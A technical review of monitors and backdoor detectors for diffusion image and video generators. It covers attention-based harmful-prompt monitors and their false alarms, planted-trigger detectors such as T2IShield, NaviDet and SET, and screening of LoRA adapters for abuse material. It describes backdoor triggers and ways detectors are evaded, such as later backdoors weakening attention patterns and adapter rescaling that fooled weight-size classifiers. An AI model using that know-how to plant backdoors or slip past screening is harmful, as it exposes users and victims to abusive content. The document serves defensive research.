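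The closest thing to a false-alarm figure is a measure of how much the defense changed harmless videos. On 100 ordinary prompts, the defended and undefended videos had an average SSIM of 0.34. SSIM measures how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and structure, and a score of 1 means the video was unchanged. With only the first gate active, the average was 0.33, so that gate must have been firing on harmless requests.

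The altered videos may still have been acceptable. A small change early in denoising can move the camera or the furniture and leave a clip that fits the prompt, and the score for change in meaning stayed close to zero, at 0.032. That score worsened with each correction, from 0.018 with the gate alone, although the paper credits the last correction with restoring quality.

A defence that changes a harmless video is tolerable, but a monitor that refused every request whose readings crossed a threshold would be unacceptable.

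### Counting harmless exceedances

The scale of the problem follows from the settings. Sixty steps and 16 blocks give 960 readings per video. An 85th-percentile threshold lets 15% of harmless readings through on the wrong side, by construction. A perfectly ordinary prompt should therefore exceed its thresholds about

960 × 0.15 = 144 times.

This counts one reading per block and step. Each is really a list of numbers, so the true count of comparisons is higher.

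The average of 144 exceedances per harmless prompt doesn't depend on how the readings are correlated, but the spread around it does. If all 960 readings were independent, nearly every harmless prompt would have between about 110 and 180 exceedances. If they all moved together, 85% of harmless prompts would have none and the other 15% would have 960. Neighbouring blocks and steps behave alike, so the actual spread is somewhere between these extremes and has to be measured on harmless prompts.

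Flagging a request whenever a single reading exceeds its threshold can't work. Even if the 960 readings carried only as much information as ten independent ones, this rule would flag 80% of harmless requests. Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem, because dividing a 5% false-alarm rate among 960 readings leaves about 0.005% for each, and a builder would need roughly 19,000 harmless prompts to see one value that extreme for any given reading.

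The better approach is to combine the readings into one score per request, such as the number of exceedances or the average of z², and then find out what scores harmless requests get. Li and colleagues do the second part with a rank rule that works for any score, although the classifier that produces theirs uses labels:

p = (1 + number of harmless scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 200 harmless prompts and a limit of 7.5%, the rule flags a request when no more than 14 of the 200 scored at least as high. These harmless prompts should be separate from the reference set, because the means and variances were fitted to the reference requests, which makes those look more typical than new ones will. With n harmless prompts, the smallest p the rule can give is 1/(n + 1), so 64 prompts can't support a false-alarm rate below 1.5%, and a rate of 0.1% takes at least 999.

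With SafeCA, attack success levelled off once the reference set held about 64 prompts. That is enough to estimate a mean to within about an eighth of a standard deviation. The 85th percentile, however, then rests on the ten highest readings, and 6% to 24% of new harmless readings could easily exceed a threshold set there. This hardly matters for a gate that only slightly changes activations, but a monitor's threshold depends on the extreme end of the harmless scores, and 64 prompts give almost no information about that.

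### Harmful content or odd wording

The separation study has a more basic problem. Its two groups differ in what they ask for and also in how they ask. Disguising tools swap words for fragments, add strange suffixes or describe things in a roundabout way, and any of these could move cross-attention away from normal with no help from the content. There are four kinds of prompt to consider:

| | Ordinary wording | Disguised wording |
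|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | SafeCA's reference prompts | Missing |
| Forbidden content | Missing | SafeCA's malicious prompts |

Comparing two opposite corners can't separate the effect of content from the effect of wording.

The control is to add the two missing groups of prompts, which are disguised requests for harmless content and blunt requests for forbidden content. A builder can produce the first group by running the same disguising tool with a harmless target, such as a tulip instead of a wound. If disguised requests for tulips score as high as disguised requests for wounds, and the blunt requests score like ordinary ones, the detector has learned to recognise strange phrasing. The new groups should match the old ones in length and subject as far as possible, since both can shift an average over attention.

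Odd wording can't be the full explanation, because some malicious prompts in these collections are worded normally. The example that Liang and colleagues print asks, in ordinary English, for a girl on the beach in a bikini with wet legs. Zhang and colleagues also describe disguised prompts whose words are each ambiguous and become risky only in combination. A detector that relied on strange phrasing would miss both kinds of prompt.

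Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Their detectors were built from trusted Alice examples alone and had to flag the faulty reasoning as anomalous. But a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name was no longer Alice.

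They therefore repeated the test with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and kept the test names out of the detector's reference set. With a Mahalanobis detector on one of the models, performance improved on only one task and was much worse on many. They also found that no detector worked across all their models and tasks. The control took little effort and changed the conclusion, and a SafeCA-style monitor would need a similar control before anyone relied on it.

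The distinction matters less for a defence, because the operator benefits either way if weakening strange words stops the attack. It matters more for a monitor, which would flag people who write in mixed languages or with unusual spelling, and might miss a plain request for something forbidden.

### What the reference set leaves out

A detector that measures distance from normal examples can flag harmless requests simply because they are unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues tested this problem in language models, using a reference set of about 206,000 harmless examples. When the harmless test examples came from the same sources as the reference set, their simpler detector had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.94 across six models. When they added two kinds of harmless text that the reference set lacked, a sentence-completion test and a collection of helpful conversations, the AUROC fell to between 0.27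 and 0.75. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, meaning the detector tended to score the unfamiliar harmless text as more suspicious than the unsafe examples.

Even on familiar text, harmless-only methods caught fewer unsafe examples than an ordinary probe trained on labels. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best harmless-only method for each of the five larger models caught 46% to 73% of unsafe examples, while the probe caught 91% to 96%.

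The same weakness makes some impressive results hard to interpret. Ganguly and colleagues report that, at a threshold catching 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, their filter flagged 2% of harmless texts, compared with 75% for the best rival. But the offensive examples came from social media and the harmless ones from sets of instructions for chatbots, so the filter may partly be detecting the difference between a tweet and an instruction. Their tests on code and human-resources text can't rule this out, because those collections supplied only the harmful examples, while the harmless ones always came from the researchers' own collection of safe text.

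Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones are a separate difficulty. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) describes HyPE, a prompt filter that learns a single number from harmless prompts, the radius of a region that should contain most of them. It flags any prompt that falls outside that region. HyPE flagged about 1% of captions of everyday photographs. On a set that pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar meaning, it had a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.68, which implies that it flagged about 44% of the harmless prompts if the set contains equal numbers of each.

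HyPE also relied on labelled data. It needed no harmful prompts to fit its radius, but its text encoder came from earlier work that had trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe examples. That training had already pushed the unsafe examples outwards, which allowed a radius to separate them from the safe ones.

The obvious remedy is to add the lookalikes to the reference set, but this widens what a harmless-only detector counts as normal and moves its boundary towards the content it should catch, because it has no harmful examples to compare with. A detector trained on labels can learn what separates a surgical photograph from a gory one. After Li and colleagues adapted theirs with 200 harmless lookalike prompts, it flagged 5.3% of 1,600 other such prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

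A few violating examples can greatly improve a detector built from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues raised the AUROC of their two methods to between 0.96 and 0.99 by correcting the scores cluster by cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. The correction worked because the unsafe examples and the unfamiliar harmless ones fell into different clusters.

Another option is to store both kinds of example and compare distances, as in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025):

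score = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest malicious group

Suppose a new but harmless style of request lies 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 12 from the nearest malicious one. Scoring by distance from the harmless group alone gives it 9, which is high. The contrastive score subtracts the distance to the malicious group, giving −3, which is on the harmless side.

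Neither remedy is available for material that a builder can't lawfully possess. In that case, the best a builder can do is make the reference set as broad as the service's real traffic, covering every language, resolution and guidance setting that users choose, and collect it again whenever the model changes. A busy service has plenty of harmless requests, though somebody still has to check that no violating ones are mixed in.

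## Detecting planted triggers from attention patterns

An operator may suspect that a downloaded generator contains a planted trigger, but only the attacker knows what the trigger is. The model behaves normally on all other prompts, so a few test pictures won't expose the trigger.

A prompt filter will find nothing to catch in the triggers used in the experiments below, which include the word "latte", the phrase "beautiful cat", the sentence "I like this photo." and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. An output filter will also pass a harmless picture, such as a zebra in place of a dog. The remaining clue is in the attention weights, where the trigger can leave traces as it takes control of the picture.

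### Maps that look alike

Each word in a prompt has an attention map, a grid of the weights that the image positions put on that word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that a trigger makes the maps of all the words look alike. Their detector averages each word's map over the 50 denoising steps, then measures how far the maps lie from their common average:

F = (1/L) Σᵢ √( Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)² )

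Here Mᵢ is the map of word i, L is the number of words, M̄ is the average of all L maps, and the inner sum runs over the positions in the grid. A low F means the maps are similar, and T2IShield flags the prompt if F is below 2.5.

Take an invented prompt of three words with 2 × 2 maps, written as top row / bottom row:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Average map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different maps | 0.7 0.1 / 0.1 0.1 | 0.1 0.7 / 0.1 0.1 | 0.1 0.1 / 0.7 0.7 | 0.3 0.3 / 0.3 0.3 |
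| Similar maps | 0.3 0.1 / 0.1 0.1 | 0.3 0.1 / 0.1 0.1 | 0.3 0.1 / 0.1 0.4 | 0.3 0.1 / 0.1 0.2 |

When the maps differ, word 1 differs from the average by 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, a distance of √0.28, or 0.53. Word 2 has the same distance and word 3 has 0.63, so F is 0.56. When the maps are similar, the distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so F is 0.13. A norm grows with the number of positions, so the cut-off of 2.5 doesn't suit this small example or a generator whose maps have a different size.

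T2IShield's other test keeps more detail. It shrinks each map to 20 numbers, computes the covariance matrix of those numbers across the words of the prompt, and passes the logarithm of that matrix to a linear classifier. The classifier was trained on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 harmless prompts. The cut-off for F was also set by comparing triggered and harmless prompts, so both tests used examples of each.

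Wang and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two families of backdoor. Rickrolling sits in the text encoder, and Villan Diffusion sits in a LoRA adapter. None of the test triggers were used in training. The last column is calculated from precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts for each trigger.

| Backdoor and test | Precision | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged |
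|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, norm | 92.5% | 97.8% | about 8% |
| Rickrolling, covariance | 96.6% | 85.8% | about 3% |
| Villan, norm | 66.1% | 95.8% | about 50% |
| Villan, covariance | 80.2% | 95.0% | about 24% |

The paper's headline F1 of 88.9% is the covariance test's average over both families, but the test's false-alarm rate on Villan is too high for any service to accept. Each test takes only about 10 milliseconds but can run only after all 50 steps, so it can't stop a generation early.

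### Attention on the end of the prompt

The same team looked next at how attention changes from step to step. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and this marker's vector tends to summarise the whole text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that attention on the marker normally changes faster than attention on the other words early in denoising. With a trigger in the prompt, it changes more slowly. Their simpler score is

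score = Σ over early steps (change in the marker's map − average change in the other maps)

where a change is the norm of the difference between a map at one step and the same map at the next. Suppose the marker's map changes by 0.010, 0.009 and 0.008 over three steps, while the other maps change by 0.012 on average each time. The score is −0.009, which is below the cut-off of 0.00048, so the detector flags the prompt.

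A more complex version treats the maps as a network, with stronger links between similar maps, and solves a differential equation for how the maps evolve together. It raised the average AUROC only from 0.862 to 0.877. Both versions need about five or six denoising steps and take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds for T2IShield.

The comparison covers five backdoors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the F1:

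| Backdoor | T2IShield norm test | Dynamic analysis, network version |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 1.000 / 0.969 | 0.998 / 0.990 |
| Villan Diffusion | 0.889 / 0.800 | 0.995 / 0.965 |
| IBA | 0.941 / 0.007 | 0.975 / 0.667 |
| EvilEdit | 0.571 / 0.078 | 0.802 / 0.748 |
| BadT2I | 0.599 / 0.222 | 0.613 / 0.605 |

Attackers have designed later backdoors to weaken the patterns that these detectors look for, and the lower rows show the effect.

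In the IBA row, the norm test ranked triggered and harmless prompts well (AUROC 0.941), yet its F1 was almost zero, so the old cut-off of 2.5 must have been in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues kept that cut-off for T2IShield but fitted their own method's cut-off on triggered prompts from the same five families. The rise in average F1 from 0.415 to 0.795 therefore exaggerates the improvement. The rise in AUROC, from 0.800 to 0.877, is a fairer measure.

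### Removing one word at a time

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaviDet*, don't rely on any particular attention pattern. They blank out each meaningful word in turn and measure how much the network's activations change at the first denoising step. They read the outputs of convolutional and other layers as well as attention. For word k,

Vₖ = change in activations / change in the prompt's text vectors

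The division corrects for the fact that removing an important word should change the picture more than removing a minor one. The prompt's score is the largest V divided by the average of the V's below the 75th percentile. If five words have V's of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.2, the score is 3.2 / 0.97, or 3.3. If the last value is 1.2 instead, the score is about 1.2.

NaviDet sets its cut-off using only harmless prompts, and flags any score more than 1.2 standard deviations above their mean score. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, this flags 11.5% of harmless prompts, which is too many for a live service, though tolerable in a laboratory comparison.

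On Stable Diffusion 1.4, NaviDet's average AUROC over eight backdoors was 0.963, against 0.780 for T2IShield's covariance test. Its lowest score was 0.855, on EvilEdit. A short caption has about six meaningful words, so NaviDet needs seven passes of the network, and it took 1.2 seconds per prompt compared with 7.4 for T2IShield. Longer prompts need more passes, and one with 60 meaningful words would need 61, more than the 50 steps used to generate the image.

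### Turning attention up and down

The detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, called SET, disturbs the attention weights instead of the prompt. It multiplies the match scores S by a factor λ before the softmax:

scaled output = softmax(λS) V

In the entropy example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the scores by λ = 0.2 changes the weights to 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, so attention spreads out. With λ = 7, the top word gets 99.9% of the attention. SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and records how far each chosen cross-attention layer's output moves from its normal value in the first five steps. A small network, trained on 1,000 harmless prompts, places similar responses close together and learns a radius that encloses most of them. SET flags any prompt whose response falls outside that radius.

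The paper supports this with a proof that, for λ close to 1, the average squared movement is roughly Γ(λ − 1)², where Γ can differ between triggered and harmless prompts. Either kind may have the larger Γ, depending on the backdoor, so it makes sense to measure distance from normal rather than just look for large responses. But the proof covers only small changes in λ, so it does not apply to a factor of 20.

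On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET reached AUROCs of 0.996 on both Rickrolling and Villan Diffusion, 0.999 on BadT2I, 0.929 on IBA and 0.834 on EvilEdit. Its average was 0.951, compared with 0.860 for the best competing method. But on IBA and EvilEdit, its accuracy at the learned radius was only 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

The experiments on SET's settings are more worrying. The AUROC was 0.951 with 1,000 harmless training prompts, but 0.618 with 800, 0.445 (worse than guessing) with 1,200, and 0.701 with 1,500. Reading three steps instead of five gave 0.420, and reading seven gave 0.683. Adding 200 harmless examples shouldn't make a sound detector this much worse. If the researchers chose the published settings by looking at these same results, much of the 0.951 may come from picking the best of many tries. Anyone who wants to use SET should first repeat its training with several different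 sets of harmless prompts.

SET also adds a lot of computation to every request. Five factors over five steps require about 25 extra network passes, a quarter to a half of the computation in a normal 50-step generation, depending on whether the probe also needs the empty-prompt run.

### Reading more than attention

Two newer detectors use signals other than cross-attention, or in addition to it. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the noise that the network predicts at consecutive steps. A trigger tends to make the difference jump at certain steps. The detector records the usual difference at each step on 500 harmless prompts, and flags a request if the difference at any monitored step exceeds the mean by a set margin. The margin ranges from 2.5 to 6 standard deviations and is wider at steps where harmless prompts vary little. This adds almost no computation because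 the generator predicts the noise anyway. The limits depend on the guidance scale, so an operator needs a separate set for each scale that users can choose.

In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) summarise the attention weights, the latent and the predicted noise at every step. They train a small network on harmless prompts to predict how this summary will change by the next step, and flag prompts where the prediction is far off. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the AUROC was between 0.970 and 0.992 for five backdoors.

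On BadT2I, attention alone gave an AUROC of 0.623, attention with the latent gave 0.888, and attention with both the latent and the noise gave 0.992. The experiment used only the earliest cross-attention layer, so a better choice of layer might have improved the score for attention alone. Still, the result supports adding the latent and the noise, which take little compute to record.

### The same detector with different scores

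Each of these papers compares its method with older ones, so several teams have tested the same detector on a backdoor of the same name. The AUROCs vary enormously:

| Who ran the test | T2IShield on BadT2I | NaviDet on EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 0.621 | 0.855 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 0.503 | not tested |
| *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | 0.998 | 0.708 |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues | 0.514 | 0.748 |
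| Li, Liu and colleagues | 0.846 | 0.955 |

The T2IShield figures are for the covariance test, except possibly those from Li, Liu and colleagues, who don't specify which test they ran. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the others used 1.4. The tests of BadT2I differ in the backdoor as well as the model. Zhai and colleagues planted a backdoor that changes a patch of the picture, while the 2025 dynamic-attention study used one that produces a particular object.

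Published AUROCs range from chance to near perfect, so any one of them is a poor guide to how a detector will do on another generator. An operator can learn more by planting a harmless trigger in a private copy of its own model and running the candidate detectors on that copy, though this tests only for the kinds of backdoor the operator thought of.

### What works on diffusion transformers

Most of the results above come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are old U-Nets, and all the experiments use still images. Only a few tests use transformers.

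Zhai and colleagues used the Rickrolling attack to plant two backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3.5. NaviDet's AUROC was 0.999 when the trigger replaced the whole prompt's meaning and 0.828 when it changed only the style. They left out T2IShield because it needs attention maps from a U-Net, which this model doesn't have. Li, Liu and colleagues read the model's joint attention instead, and report 0.927 for their method and 0.825 for NaviDet, also against Rickrolling.

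Rickrolling changes the text encoder, not the transformer, so these tests don't show what happens when the transformer is altered. Wang, Gu and colleagues came closer to testing that on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with BadT2I, which an attacker plants by fine-tuning the generator. NaviDet's AUROC was 0.505, no better than guessing. Their own method scored 0.830 with a one-token trigger and 0.921 with a sentence trigger, after they switched from comparing noise predictions to comparing successive latents.

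The difference could come from the backdoor, the model version or the way each team adapted NaviDet. For now, the latents and predicted noise are a better starting point for monitoring a transformer than any of the attention patterns found in U-Nets.

### What a flag says about the model

A flag for a planted trigger is mainly evidence about the model, not the user. A user who typed "beautiful cat" probably wanted a beautiful cat, and someone who pasted a prompt from a gallery may not have noticed that one letter came from another alphabet, so suspending either account would punish a victim of the planted trigger.

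A single flag is weak evidence that a model has been compromised. In the published tests, the model was known to be compromised and about half the prompts contained the trigger. On a clean model every flag is a false alarm, and NaviDet's published cut-off would flag about one harmless prompt in nine. A word that keeps appearing in one model's flagged prompts but is rare in its other prompts is stronger evidence and deserves a closer look.

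To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, T2IShield splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half, and keeps a half whose picture still resembles the original, repeating this until one token is left. If neither picture resembles the original, it dismisses the flag. This search had an F1 of 0.86 but took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 for an ordinary generation, so it makes sense only for prompts that have already been flagged. Li, Liu and colleagues instead replace each word with fillers such as "the" and look for a drop in the suspicion score. Their method found the exact trigger in 98.8% of prompts with one-token triggers and 89.2% of those with whole-sentence triggers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figure was 87.5%.

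Once the operator has confirmed a trigger, the sensible response is to stop serving that model and warn whoever supplied it. If the model is hard to replace, the operator may be able to repair it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues edited the text encoder to treat the trigger as empty text, which cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's picture from 97% to 1%. Wang, Gu and colleagues repaired models without needing to know the trigger. They wrote 100 variations of one flagged prompt and retrained the model on them for about three minutes, using pictures from a clean model as a guide. Across four backdoors, the attacker's success rate fell from 85% to 1.5%.

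## Screening fine-tuned adapters before anyone runs them

People who use an adapter built for abuse usually know what it does, unlike someone prompting a model that has a planted trigger. The site that hosts the adapter may be the only party that doesn't know, but it can check the file at upload, before anyone makes a picture with it.

A LoRA adapter leaves the generator's own weights alone and adds a small correction to some of them:

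layer output = W x + B A x

W is one of the generator's weight matrices, x is the layer's input, and B and A are two thin matrices that the adapter's maker trained. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while thin matrices with a width (called the rank) of 16 hold 32,000 between them. Because an adapter is so small, it takes little compute to train from a small set of pictures and is easy to share.

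### Why a host can't rely on descriptions or test pictures

Adapters are a common route to misuse. Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, cite a study of 221,304 files on the model-sharing site CivitAI, which flagged 15% of them as targeting real people. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* describes research by Stanford and Indiana universities into the requests that CivitAI users post for others to fulfil. Most asked for an adapter instead of a picture, as did 86% of the requests for deepfakes. (CivitAI banned all deepfakes of real people in May 2025, after the researchers had finished.)

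Hosts mostly depend on what uploaders write about their own files. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected the descriptions and training records of 63,288 image adapters from one large platform. Only 21% had a detailed training record, and another 45% had little more than the base model, a step count and one trigger word. Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, 22 showed the full pattern expected of a hidden trigger. Either hidden triggers are rare, or the people who add them don't leave evidence in the file.

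A host can normally check an adapter by generating a few images with it, but testing for child sexual abuse material this way is itself a crime in many countries. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* explains that US law forbids generating it for any purpose. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own possession law, but Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that this does not protect testers from stricter federal law.

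In November 2025, PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers in Britain could be criminally liable for creating such material even in a safety test. Under the Crime and Policing Act, ministers will be able to let approved organisations possess, for testing, generators optimised for abuse material, according to the government's factsheet (2026).

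The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying such a generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers any program or electronic information adapted for the purpose, so it would cover an adapter. A host that stores users' files is not liable if it didn't know what a file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. The section did not take effect when the Act became law, and the published text still marks it as prospective. The section doesn't specify whether a high classifier score counts as knowledge, so a host would want legal advice before it starts screening.

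### How Gaussian probing works

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, propose a test that produces no pictures. They work at MIT, Boston University and the child-safety charity Thorn, and presented the method, Gaussian probing, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. It goes like this:

1. Load the adapter into the generator it was made for.
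2. Start from random noise with an empty prompt, and run denoising steps.
3. At each step, save the activations at a few chosen layers. Never run the decoder.
4. Repeat with many samples of noise, and average everything.
5. Train a linear classifier on the averages from adapters whose purpose is already known.

For each layer, the average is

Ψ(Δ) = (1 / mT) Σᵢ Σₜ hₜ(νᵢ, Δ)

where Δ is the adapter, νᵢ is the i-th noise sample, m is the number of samples, T is the number of steps, and hₜ is the layer's activation at step t. The classifier turns Ψ into one score per class and picks the highest. In the main experiment the classes were harmless, adult and child sexual abuse.

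An empty prompt is enough because the correction B A x applies to whatever passes through the layer, including pure noise. Averaging over many samples then reduces the effect of any one starting point. The paper proves that the average converges as m grows, but this follows from the law of large numbers and doesn't show that the averages differ between classes, which has to be tested by experiment.

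Screening takes place before release and gives one verdict per file. It uses the same kind of data as a runtime monitor and also requires choosing which layers to read. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, reading both the text encoder and the U-Net raised recall by 28 percentage points over the better of the two alone, since some adapters change only the text encoder. On Flux, layers from the first, middle and last thirds of the transformer did about equally well. Screening can't cover what users later ask for. A runtime monitor has to handle those requests, along with the harmless shifts that ordinary adapters cause in its readings.

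Screening also doesn't need to be fast. With 512 noise samples and 30 steps, screening one adapter takes 15,360 passes of the network, about as many as generating 150 guided pictures at 50 steps each. Wukong reports a step time of 0.14 seconds for SDXL. On the same graphics card, screening one adapter would take about 18 minutes if that time covers two passes, or 36 if it covers one, so the card could screen 40 to 80 adapters a day. Zewe reports thousands of new model variations a month, so a handful of cards might keep up.

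A single decoder call turns a fully denoised latent into a picture. Zewe quotes Suriyakumar as saying that the team never runs the model to the end. Africa and colleagues ran all 30 steps when they reproduced the method, but they used harmless adapters. An operator screening real uploads should find out how much of the denoising process it can legally run.

### Comparing harmless datasets with one another

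For the controlled study, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 harmless adapters and 1,000 adapters on adult pornography for each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux.1-dev. They chose the rank, learning rate, number of steps and number of training images at random so that a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a training recipe. They compared Gaussian probing with a simpler baseline, which compresses the adapter's raw weights with a random projection and classifies the result.

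Both methods were almost perfect when the test adapters came from the same datasets as the training adapters. A harder test held out one harmless dataset and one adult dataset from training. In that test, the raw weights did better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, and probing did better on SDXL.

A classifier can score well by learning which dataset an adapter came from, because every dataset in the study was either wholly harmless or wholly adult. The evidence above would probably lead a builder to pick the raw weights, which need no graphics card. To check what the features reflect, the researchers trained classifiers to tell pairs of datasets apart. If the features mainly reflect sexual content, two harmless datasets should be hard to separate (AUROC near 0.5), and so should two adult ones, while a harmless and an adult dataset should be easy to separate.

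Gaussian probing behaved this way on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux. On SDXL, its features also contained some information about which dataset was used for training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux, the raw weights were enough to distinguish datasets, whether or not the datasets belonged to the same class.

This is a good control, and the detectors in the earlier sections would benefit from something like it. But it supports somewhat less than the paper claims, because it shows that the raw weights contain a shortcut, not that the classifier relied on it. Holding out whole datasets already makes the shortcut hard to use, and the raw weights still gave better results on two of the three models.

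The near-chance scores are also a little surprising. One of the harmless datasets, WikiArt, holds paintings, while most of the others hold photographs, so an adapter trained on it should change the generator differently. Gaussian probing can detect harmless differences. For example, when Africa and colleagues applied it to adapters trained on single subjects such as birds or textures, it distinguished seven categories with an average AUROC of 0.986. The broad, mixed datasets in the controlled study probably moved the generator very little in any direction, so there was little to detect. Real adapters tend to be narrow, so harmless uploads may vary much more than the harmless adapters in the controlled study.

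### What happens when someone rescales an adapter

The next experiment used SDXL adapters that Suriyakumar and colleagues downloaded from CivitAI. They report 1,118 adapters, but the classes, 493 harmless and 525 adult, add up to 1,018. At first the raw weights and Gaussian probing did equally well.

The adult adapters were bigger than the harmless ones. Their median rank was 64, against 32, and their median learning rate was twice as high. A classifier given only the norm of each layer's correction did about as well as one given the projected weights. The size of a correction is some evidence of its maker's habits but very little evidence of its content, and an uploader can change the size.

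To test this, they trained both classifiers on unmodified adapters, then tested them on adapters whose corrections they had rescaled to the same norm in every layer:

| Method | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.920 | 0.832 |
| Gaussian probing | 0.924 | 0.943 |

The raw-weight classifier's uncertainty also grew, from ±0.012 to ±0.095. The new interval includes its old score, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a classifier this erratic is no use for screening anyway. The small rise for probing may well be chance, so the result shows only that rescaling didn't hurt it, and rescaling is one of many manipulations. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask researchers who find others to report them privately before publishing.

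### The result on real abuse adapters

The main test used adapters that people had actually specialised for child sexual abuse material. Authorised organisations kept these files throughout. Suriyakumar and colleagues never held them and deliberately left their source out of the paper. The comparison groups were around 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from CivitAI.

| Base model | Abuse adapters found | True recall at least | Harmless adapters flagged | Adult adapters flagged |
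|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 of 18 | 85% | under 1% | 2% to 4% |
| SDXL | 34 of 34 | 92% | under 1% | 2% to 4% |
| Flux.1-dev | 74 of 74 | 96% | 4.21% | 1.90% |

The third column is the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall. If the true recall is p, the chance of finding all n adapters is pⁿ, and the bound is the p at which that chance drops to 5%. For n = 18 the bound is 0.85, since 0.85¹⁸ is about 0.05. The "100 percent" in Zewe's article is a fair account of what happened, but the Stable Diffusion 1.5 result is compatible with a method that misses one adapter in seven. The 100 percent also refers only to recall, and the last two columns show that the method makes mistakes.

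Those two columns combine statements that seem to conflict. In the paper's text, the highest false-alarm rates are on Flux, at 4.21% of harmless adapters and 1.90% of adult ones. A figure caption gives under 1% for harmless adapters and 2% to 4% for adult ones. Both can be right, because the caption's figure for harmless adapters covers only the two older models and 1.90% rounds to 2%. But the caption would fit just as well if the text had swapped the two Flux numbers, so the raw counts are worth checking before relying on them.

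The paper suggests that some of the adult adapters may have been flagged correctly, because their makers may have trained them partly on abuse material. That's plausible, so the false-alarm rate for adult adapters is unknown. With most detectors, a reviewer can check a flag by looking at the picture. Here nobody is legally allowed to generate the picture, so the reviewer has to rely on the uploader's history, the description and the sample images, or pass the case to an organisation with legal permission to investigate.

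The bounds also assume that the adapters are a random sample of those in circulation, but authorised organisations hold only files that somebody has already found, and several may come from the same maker. All the comparison adapters came from CivitAI, so if the abuse adapters came from elsewhere, the classifier could have learned differences in training software or base checkpoint. The controlled study dealt with this by comparing datasets within a class, which here would require abuse adapters from several separate sources. Finally, the Flux test used only 4 noise samples per adapter instead of 512, for security and computing reasons. It still found all 74, which is encouraging, and more samples might reduce the false alarms.

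### Reading the weights without running the model

Africa and colleagues avoid running the generator at all. They read the adapter's weights, but take only the direction of each correction and ignore its size. In the simplest case, the correction is

ΔW x = γ (a · x) w

where a is the cue that switches the adapter on, w is what it then adds to the layer's output, and γ is its strength. The researchers extract w for each cross-attention layer using a standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, and join the results into one list. Doubling γ leaves w unchanged, so rescaling has no effect. In their test, the AUROC was 0.992 both before and after they equalised the norms. The weakness that Suriyakumar and colleagues found therefore belongs to classifiers that use the size of the weights, and weight reading in general can avoid it.

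They trained only on harmless adapters, using the apparent age of the people in synthetic face pictures as a lawful stand-in:

| Task on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Weight directions | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Child, youth or adult faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven broad subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

The scores are average AUROCs. Combining the two methods on the seven subjects gave 0.993 to 0.995, so each detects something the other misses. The comparison is slightly unfair to probing, because the probe here read only the U-Net's middle block, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues found they needed several layers.

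The weight method has its own dependence on datasets. The researchers trained a bird detector on adapters from one bird collection and tested it on another, and the AUROC fell from 0.957 to between 0.77 and 0.85. They take this as proof that it detects birds rather than datasets. It seems to detect some of each. It also weakens when a maker hides the subject behind a trigger word, with the average AUROC for age falling from 1.00 to 0.83. (The paper compares that with a "chance floor" of 0.33, but chance for an AUROC is 0.5.)

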